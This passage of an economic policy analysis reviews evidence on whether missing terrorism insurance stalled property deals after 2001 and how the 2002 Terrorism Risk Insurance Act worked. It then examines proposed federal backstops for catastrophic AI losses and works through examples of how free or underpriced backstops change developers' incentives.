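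Suppose lenders consider 1,000 deals in a weak year and 150 fail. Those involved in 60 of the failures mention terrorism insurance, but 50 of those deals would have failed anyway because rents were too low. A survey would count 60 deals stopped by missing insurance when the true number was 10. Examples of stalled projects are easy to collect because anyone who lost a deal can name a reason. Measuring the effect of the missing insurance requires finding out how many deals would have failed even if it had been available, and neither trade group asked that.

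### What banks told the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve came closer to a useful comparison in April 2002, when it asked 56 large American banks and 21 branches and agencies of foreign banks how their rejection rates had changed since the attacks (*Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey*, 2002). The questions concerned "high profile" properties, such as landmark buildings, stadiums and large shopping malls.

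Among American banks that had received applications for such loans, 90% were rejecting about the same share as before. Almost three-quarters required terrorism insurance on fewer than 10% of these loans. If a borrower couldn't get the required cover, the banks said they would most likely ask for more collateral and accept partial cover. Nearly 80% had seen little or no change in demand from borrowers who couldn't find affordable insurance.

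Brostoff (2002), in *Report May Endanger Backstop Bill*, wrote that the finding could cripple the campaign for a backstop. A supporter of the bill replied in National Underwriter's *Loans Still Coming Despite Terror Risks* (2002) that developers faced prohibitive prices and that construction would increase if Congress acted.

The reply has some merit, because a developer who gives up before applying for a loan never appears in a rejection rate. Four American banks reported substantially weaker demand for this reason, and seven reported moderately weaker demand. The survey also excluded other lenders, such as pension funds and insurance companies, and many borrowers' policies had not yet come up for renewal. Still, six American banks, which held about 8% of the country's commercial property loans, required terrorism cover on more than 90% of their high-profile loans. A shortage could hurt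 their customers badly while barely affecting most borrowers, so both kinds of survey can be accurate.

### Downgraded mortgage securities

Many large property loans end up in commercial mortgage-backed securities, bonds that pay investors from the borrowers' repayments. Rating agencies grade these bonds by risk. In May 2002 Moody's put 14 deals, each backed by one building or a few large loans, on review over terrorism insurance, according to Asset Securitization Report's *CMBS*. Moody's began cutting ratings that September.

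Another agency, Fitch, cut nine classes of bonds worth nearly $834 million from AAA, the top grade, to AA. The bonds depended on a Houston mall, a Maryland office complex and an office tower at 280 Park Avenue in New York, according to *MBA Condemns Absence of Terrorism Insurance Following Fitch Downgrades* (2002). In *Terrorism Strikes Again* (2002), an official of the mortgage bankers' association called a Moody's downgrade that October a sign of a "systemic problem" and predicted that properties would not get financing.

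Moody's reversed some of its downgrades after the Act let owners buy more cover. It restored 12 classes in two deals, including the one on 280 Park Avenue, to their original ratings, according to National Mortgage News' *Terror-Linked CMBS Deals Upgraded*. South Korea's oil imports similarly fell while cover was missing in 2012 and recovered when it came back.

That is good evidence that the missing cover made some bonds riskier, but weak evidence that it stopped anyone from building. The agencies had decided to count insurance in their ratings, so losing cover was bound to affect a rating. The buildings already existed, and AA is still a very high grade. The problem was not widespread either. Most of these securities pooled many loans, and investors quoted in Asset Securitization Report's *Single-asset CMBS bonds at risk* expected little effect outside deals that relied on one property or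 a few large loans.

### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

Insurers had asked for a national pool with the government as insurer of last resort, modelled loosely on one that Britain set up in 1993 after IRA bombings. The White House rejected that plan and in October 2001 proposed to share losses with insurers directly. The House passed its own bill that November, but the Senate adjourned in December without agreement, mainly because the parties disagreed over limits on lawsuits. President Bush signed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act on November 26, 2002.

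The Act cancelled the exclusions that states had approved. Insurers had to offer commercial customers terrorism cover on materially the same terms as their other cover. Customers didn't have to buy it, and the Act did not regulate the price. The Act covered only attacks that were carried out on behalf of foreign interests and caused more than $5 million in losses, and it left out nuclear, chemical and biological attacks.

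In return, the government shared the losses. Each insurer covered its own claims up to a retention, which was 7% of its previous year's premiums in 2003, 10% in 2004 and 15% in 2005. The government paid 90% of claims above the retention, and the insurer paid 10%. The table shows how an insurer with $2 billion of premiums would split $1 billion of claims with the government.

| Year of attack | Retention | Insurer's 10% of the rest | Insurer's total | Government's payment |
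|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $140 million | $86 million | $226 million | $774 million |
| 2004 | $200 million | $80 million | $280 million | $720 million |
| 2005 | $300 million | $70 million | $370 million | $630 million |

The Treasury would then recover its money through a surcharge of up to 3% a year on property and casualty premiums. Recovery was compulsory up to an industry-wide level ($10 billion in 2003) and optional beyond it. If the insurer in the table were the only one with claims, the Treasury would get its whole payment back from policyholders across the country. The backstop therefore worked like a loan unless an attack was very large, in which case it could become a subsidy. Insurers and the government together would pay no more than $100 billion.

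Insurers paid nothing in advance for this reinsurance. Brown and colleagues object that providing it free weakens the incentive to make buildings safer and leaves private reinsurers unable to compete.

### How share prices reacted

If missing cover was choking the property business, investors should have welcomed the Act. Brown and colleagues tested this on 13 events, from the first proposals in October 2001 to Bush's signature. For each event, they estimated the following equation for every company in an industry:

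*R* = *α* + *βM* + *γD* + *ε*

*R* is the share's return on a given day and *M* is the return of the whole market. *D* equals 1 on days close to the event and 0 on other days, *α* and *β* describe how the share normally behaves, and *ε* is random noise. *γ* is the "abnormal" return, the part the market doesn't explain. If a share normally matches the market and falls 2% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is −3%. The researchers added up these returns over several days and averaged them across the industry. They estimated each industry's equations jointly because the same news affects all the companies in an industry at once.

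The table compares the Senate's passage of the Act with the collapse of the talks eleven months earlier, which should have had the opposite effect. Real estate investment trusts (REITs) are companies that own property and sell shares in it.

| Industry | Passage, November 2002 | Collapse of talks, December 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Property and casualty insurers | Fell 2.95% over 11 trading days | No significant change |
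| Insurance agents and brokers | Fell 5.03% over 11 trading days | No significant change |
| REITs | Fell | Rose |
| Banks | Fell over the longer periods | Rose |
| Construction companies | No significant change | Rose over the longest period only |
| Utilities | Rose 2.39% in the five days to the vote | Rose over at least one period |

Property owners and banks were supposed to be among the main beneficiaries, yet their shares fell when the Act passed and rose when it seemed to have failed. Brown and colleagues offer three explanations. Insurers had lost the right to refuse terrorism cover. Investors may have expected the government to bail companies out after an attack anyway, perhaps more generously than the Act would. And the Act may have blocked better private insurance.

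The pattern wasn't perfectly consistent, since bank shares also rose on good news about the Senate bill in June 2002. The fall in life insurers' shares is harder to explain. The Act didn't cover life insurers, so Brown and colleagues treated them as a comparison group, but life insurers' shares fell 4.68% around its passage, more than those of the insurers it covered. Brown and colleagues suggest that investors worried insurance markets in general would become less efficient, but something unrelated may equally have pushed insurance shares down in those weeks.

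REIT shares are also an ambiguous measure of whether the Act worked. REITs mostly own finished buildings, and a backstop that revived construction would bring them new competitors, which could lower their share prices.

The study is strong evidence against the claim that the property industry badly needed rescuing. It is weaker evidence on whether a lack of cover stopped some projects, because it included at most 28 construction companies, so small effects would be hard to detect. Construction figures do not support the case for the Act either. Spending on new offices had mostly been falling since early 2001 and showed little sign of recovery by August 2003, and construction employment did not rebound.

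### Private cover with and without the backstop

Commercial insurance premiums were already rising much more slowly by the third quarter of 2002, before the Act, and some terrorism cover was returning. Brown and colleagues compare this with the 1990s, when hurricane and earthquake insurance recovered after two huge disasters without federal reinsurance. They accept that terrorism is harder to insure, since a nuclear bomb in a large city could cost trillions of dollars.

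Philipp's *Terrorism insurance pricing*, written for Moody's five months after the Act, reported that rates had clearly fallen, even for Manhattan offices. Either the Act or a recovering private market could explain the fall. The paper also noted that cover for domestic terrorism was reappearing, sometimes at no charge. The backstop applied only to foreign terrorism, so insurers were offering this cover without federal help, though they may simply have thought that a domestic attack would cost less.

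Most businesses did not buy terrorism insurance once insurers had to offer it. In a survey that brokers published in March 2003, 19% of small clients, 22% of medium-sized clients and 29% of large clients were buying it. Some lenders may have stopped requiring it, and some owners may have found it too expensive. Either way, these businesses kept operating without it, which suggests that the earlier lack of insurance had not been stopping them.

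Views of the Act stayed divided. Brown, Kroszner and Jenn had argued in *Federal Terrorism Risk Insurance* that a temporary program might be worth its cost while private insurers rebuilt their capacity. R. Glenn Hubbard, who was an economic adviser to Bush when the Act passed, later co-wrote a report for Analysis Group that credited the Act with improving the market and steadying the economy. PropertyCasualty360 reported in *Study Details TRIA's Economic Impacts* (2006) that insurance industry trade groups had commissioned the report.

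Congress meant the program to end in 2005 but has repeatedly renewed it. Trout reports that firms now sell models of terrorism risk, and that underwriters consider them very uncertain but better than nothing. Nobody knows how much foreign terrorism cover insurers would sell if they relied on those models alone, because the backstop has never lapsed for long enough to show this.

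## Proposals for a federal backstop and what they would change

Congress created the terrorism backstop after an attack had cost insurers more than $30 billion. AI has caused no comparable loss, so anyone who wants a backstop for it must persuade Congress to act on a forecast of losses. Some proposals assume that developers take too little care because they could never pay for a catastrophe, while others assume that companies hold back because they can't get insurance.

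### A compulsory indemnity with fees based on risk

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the government promise to pay for AI disasters and charge developers in return. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. Trout was an independent researcher at the time and did not yet work for an insurer.

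This plan does not assume that a lack of insurance holds developers back. Trout worries that developers could not pay damages for the largest losses, so the threat of lawsuits does too little to make them careful. The fee would make them pay for the danger in advance. He accepts that a government could not pay for human extinction either, and says the plan can also be seen as a tax on harm to others.

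Setting a fee based on risk requires an estimate of the risk. The nuclear program avoided making one by multiplying each plant's maximum power by a fixed number. Trout points out that this fee could not have given operators any incentive to reduce risk, except by limiting the size of the plant. He proposes that the government regularly survey experts, including AI developers, and set the fees from their answers.

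The survey would reward good answers through the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers and predicts how the others will answer, and an answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the experts predicted. If they predict that 20% of the group will put the chance of some disaster above 1%, and 35% do, those 35% earn the bonus. People who hold a view tend to think it more widespread than other people do, so experts expect the others to underestimate how common their own honest answers are. The method works only if they also expect most of the others to be honest.

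Developers would still want to understate the risk, because they pay the fee. Trout suggests the government could ignore a developer's own estimate when calculating that developer's fee. This would remove the reason to understate the risk but create a reason to exaggerate it, since higher fees would hurt rivals. The bonuses would have to outweigh that temptation, and Trout says the method needs more testing.

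His sample survey question shares some of the weakness of the nuclear formula. It asks how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power, so a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same fee unless the survey also asked about particular companies.

Part of the money would go to safety research, under a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would raise the total to $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing.

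### A requirement to buy insurance

In a companion paper, Trout dealt with catastrophes that insurers might still be able to cover. He recommended making developers liable even when they were not at fault, capping what they could owe, and requiring them to insure against that liability. A bankrupt company can't pay more than it has, so a cap set well above developers' assets, as he proposed, would do little to shield them. He thought that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

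In the earlier example, a company with $100 billion in assets faced an expected cost of $1 billion from a 1% chance of a $500 billion loss. If the law capped its liability at $200 billion and required cover up to the cap, a fair premium would be $2 billion, so the company would have more reason for caution than it has now, despite the cap. Finding a seller would be difficult, since $200 billion is 4,000 times the limit on Munich Re's AI policy.

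Trout, by then working for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, developed the idea further in 2025. He argued for a requirement covering only the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, rather than a broad requirement with low limits. His version would encourage a few big developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. A single insurer can pay for safety research without helping competitors and enforce strict rules without losing customers to them.

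This proposal also assumes that developers take too little care. Trout blames this partly on "charity hazard", the carelessness that comes from expecting a government rescue.

### The layered plans of 2026

The AI insurance blueprint that Trout and colleagues published in July 2026 would divide a catastrophic loss into layers. Private insurers would pay first, then developers would pay collectively, perhaps through a mutual insurer, and the government would pay the rest. Of the 37 authors, 14 worked for insurers or insurance brokers, one for OpenAI and one for Anthropic. Not all the authors endorsed every claim, and they did not write on behalf of their employers.

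The blueprint does not claim that a lack of insurance has stopped a developer from releasing a model. It says businesses already hesitate to use AI and warns that a much sharper halt could come later. In its worst case, a disaster does about $100 billion of direct damage, insurers suddenly withdraw, and the resulting slowdown costs the economy several trillion dollars. The blueprint compares this to 2001, when it says the collapse of terrorism insurance "froze construction". Banks' reports to the Federal Reserve in 2002 suggest a much milder effect.

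The best argument offered for promising a federal backstop early is that the government can ask for something in return. Proposed conditions include security requirements, disclosure rules and fees. The government could also give insurers summary scores that no private company could produce, drawn from its classified tests of how much a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons.

The blueprint calls the terrorism backstop a "straight subsidy" and prefers the nuclear arrangements. CSIS also recommends the nuclear approach, although one of its key judgments calls for a backstop modeled on the terrorism Act. According to CSIS, the blueprint sketches a private layer of roughly $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, with the government covering losses above both.

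Reactor owners have taken over the top layer of nuclear coverage from the government, but both papers describe the system as if the government still provided it. Copying today's system would therefore limit AI developers' liability without guaranteeing that anyone would pay victims beyond the limit. Insurance pools were also selling nuclear policies before the Price-Anderson Act, although CSIS writes that private insurers covered nuclear risk only after the government agreed to take the worst losses.

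Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, wants Congress to prepare the backstop in stages. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, and state and federal officials would identify which losses are really uninsurable. Congress would also have to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe, how large the losses must be, and who certifies that one has happened. Allen cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack.

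The restraint that worries Allen is mostly among businesses that use AI, and a backstop would help them only indirectly. It might persuade insurers to drop their exclusions, because they would no longer fear thousands of claims from a single faulty model. But it would not pay a builder's $5 million claim unless that claim were part of a much larger disaster, because the claim alone is far too small to reach the government's layer.

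Even the claim about businesses is disputed. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company who co-wrote the blueprint, said legal liability had kept larger companies from using AI more widely, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Others in the industry called such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance.

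*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, proposes a program like the one for nuclear power, partly to ensure that people harmed by AI receive compensation. That reason for a backstop applies even if a lack of insurance isn't holding back AI development.

### What developers and Congress have asked for

Some industry officials have called for a federal liability backstop, according to the October 2026 Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted. The article doesn't name them or their employers, so it isn't clear whether the calls came from developers or insurers.

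Sam Altman predicted something similar in October 2025 without asking for it. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether the federal government would end up insuring AI companies, as he mistakenly said it does nuclear plants. Altman said he expected the government to be "the insurer of last resort" because he thought AI's economic impact would be so large. But he did not expect it to write policies as it "maybe" does for nuclear power, and added, "I don't want them writing our insurance policies."

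In a later post, Altman wrote that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions, and that "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," according to PC Gamer. This is consistent with his earlier statement if the government would pay the victims of a disaster and let the company go bankrupt, but not if it would keep the company in business.

No member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill to create an AI backstop. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several AI bills that members had introduced or announced by September. The Frontier Act would require audits of developers and let the commerce secretary suspend work that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Other bills would require developers to be able to shut down their models, commission guidelines for AI agents, or ban superintelligence.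 None of these bills would pay for losses. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* says the competing proposals in Congress are unlikely to advance soon.

In April 2026 OpenAI backed a different kind of protection, an Illinois bill (SB 3444) that would limit lawsuits over harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). To qualify, a developer would have to show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Like a free backstop, the bill would reduce what a disaster costs the developer, but the victims would bear the loss. Some people in government and industry oppose any such limit on liability because they think the threat of lawsuits makes developers manage their risks, according to Mondaq.

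### How a free backstop changes a developer's decision

A federal backstop could encourage recklessness even if a lack of insurance isn't holding developers back. A developer that releases models without insurance still stands to lose its own money, and a government promise to cover losses would reduce that risk.

Suppose the government promises, at no charge, to pay any loss above a $20 billion retention for the company with $100 billion in assets. If the $500 billion disaster happens, the company pays $20 billion and keeps the other $80 billion. With a 1% chance of disaster, its expected cost falls from $1 billion to $0.2 billion. The company would now gain from taking on a project worth $0.5 billion to it, which was not worth the risk before.

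A fair fee would have the opposite effect. The government would expect to pay 1% of $480 billion, so it would charge $4.8 billion. Including the retention, the company's expected cost would be $5 billion, so it would drop even a project worth $3 billion that it would have released uninsured.

| Arrangement | Company's expected cost | Project worth $0.5 billion | Project worth $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
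| No insurance and no backstop | $1 billion | Dropped | Released |
| Free backstop above $20 billion | $0.2 billion | Released | Released |
| Compulsory backstop with a fair fee | $5 billion | Dropped | Dropped |

Each project does $5 billion of expected harm, so from society's point of view the company should drop both.

The company gave up the $0.5 billion project because it could have lost $100 billion of its own money. Lack of insurance was not the reason, since full cover at a fair price would have cost ten times what the project was worth. The free backstop removes most of the company's potential loss, so it can encourage risk even if uninsurability restrains nobody.

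The promise helps victims, who would otherwise bear an expected $4 billion of the harm. Taxpayers take on an expected $4.8 billion, of which $4 billion goes to victims and $0.8 billion protects the company's own assets.

A richer company would receive a larger share of the benefit. A free backstop would save a developer with $1 trillion an expected $4.8 billion, six times what it would save the company with $100 billion. The richer developer's victims would gain nothing, because it would have paid them anyway. On these figures, Google and Meta might gain more from a free backstop than OpenAI or Anthropic.

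CSIS says its backstop would never pay out, and so would cost nothing, if the optimists about AI insurance are right. But a backstop changes decisions as soon as the government promises it. In the example, the company releases a model it would otherwise have held back, even though there is a 99% chance that the government never pays.

An industry pool leaves some of the cost with developers but splits it among them. Suppose four developers share a $20 billion pool equally, on top of a $0.5 billion private layer, and the government covers the rest for free. A developer that caused the $500 billion disaster would owe at most $5.5 billion, so its expected cost would be $55 million. The other three would owe $15 billion between them, which would give them a strong reason to watch it. This is the peer pressure that a mutual is meant to create under the blueprint. But they are also its competitors,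 so it might not want to show them its work.

A backstop is easier to defend for smaller losses, where a lack of insurance can actually hold companies back. In the earlier example with a $50 billion loss, the company dropped a project worth $0.68 billion because it couldn't get insurance, although the expected damage was only $0.5 billion. Suppose it could pay the first $20 billion of a loss without financial distress, and the government charged a fair premium of $0.3 billion to cover the rest. The company's expected cost would then be $0.5 billion, less than the project is worth, so it would go ahead.

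### When a free backstop would not add risk

The result holds only if the retention is smaller than the company's assets. If the government paid only the damages that remained after the company had lost everything, the company's expected cost would stay at $1 billion. The promise would help only the victims, so few developers would lobby for that version.

A backstop's effect also depends on the company taking liability seriously. A developer that ignores the risk of lawsuits will release the same models with or without a backstop, and one that badly underestimates the danger will behave in much the same way. If its founders think the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, they see an expected cost of $10 million without the backstop and $2 million with it, and an $8 million difference won't determine whether they release a model worth billions. A fee would still affect them, because they would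 have to pay it before training even if they didn't believe in the danger.

A developer may also expect the government to rescue it even without a formal backstop. If the developer is certain it will never have to pay more than $20 billion, its expected cost is already $0.2 billion. A free backstop would then add nothing, and a fair fee would raise that cost to $5 billion. The best argument for a formal program with fees, made in both Trout's 2024 paper and the blueprint, is that a government can't credibly promise not to help after a disaster, so it already bears the risk and might as well charge for it.

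But an expected rescue doesn't have the same effect as a guaranteed one. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance of a rescue, its expected cost is $0.6 billion, and it still drops the project worth $0.5 billion. A free backstop would make the rescue certain, and the company would release the model. Government help for victims also doesn't necessarily protect the company. If the government compensated them and let the company go bankrupt, the company would lose its $100 billion and its expected cost would still be $1 billion.

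Finally, the conditions attached to a backstop might make the work safer. If they halved the chance of disaster, they would reduce the expected harm from a project that was going ahead anyway by $2.5 billion. But the $0.5 billion project would be worth its risk to society only if the conditions reduced the chance from 1 in 100 to below 1 in 1,000. Congress could impose the same conditions by law without offering any money.

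### Fees that are too low

A backstop can act as a subsidy even if the government charges a fee for it. With the backstop, the company's expected cost is $0.2 billion plus the fee, so any fee below $0.8 billion leaves it less cautious than it would be with no protection. The fair fee is $4.8 billion. But if the government thought the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000 when it was really 1 in 100, it would charge $0.48 billion, and a company that knew the true odds would take more risks than it would without the backstop.

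An error of that size is quite likely. The experts who advised the Brookhaven researchers in 1957 gave odds of a major reactor accident that differed by a factor of 10,000, even though the danger from reactors was better understood than the danger from a future AI model.

A voluntary program would not solve the problem. A company that knew its own odds would join only if the fee were below $0.8 billion, so every company that joined would receive a subsidy. To make developers more careful than they are now, the program would have to be compulsory, as Trout's is, and charge them more than they would willingly pay.
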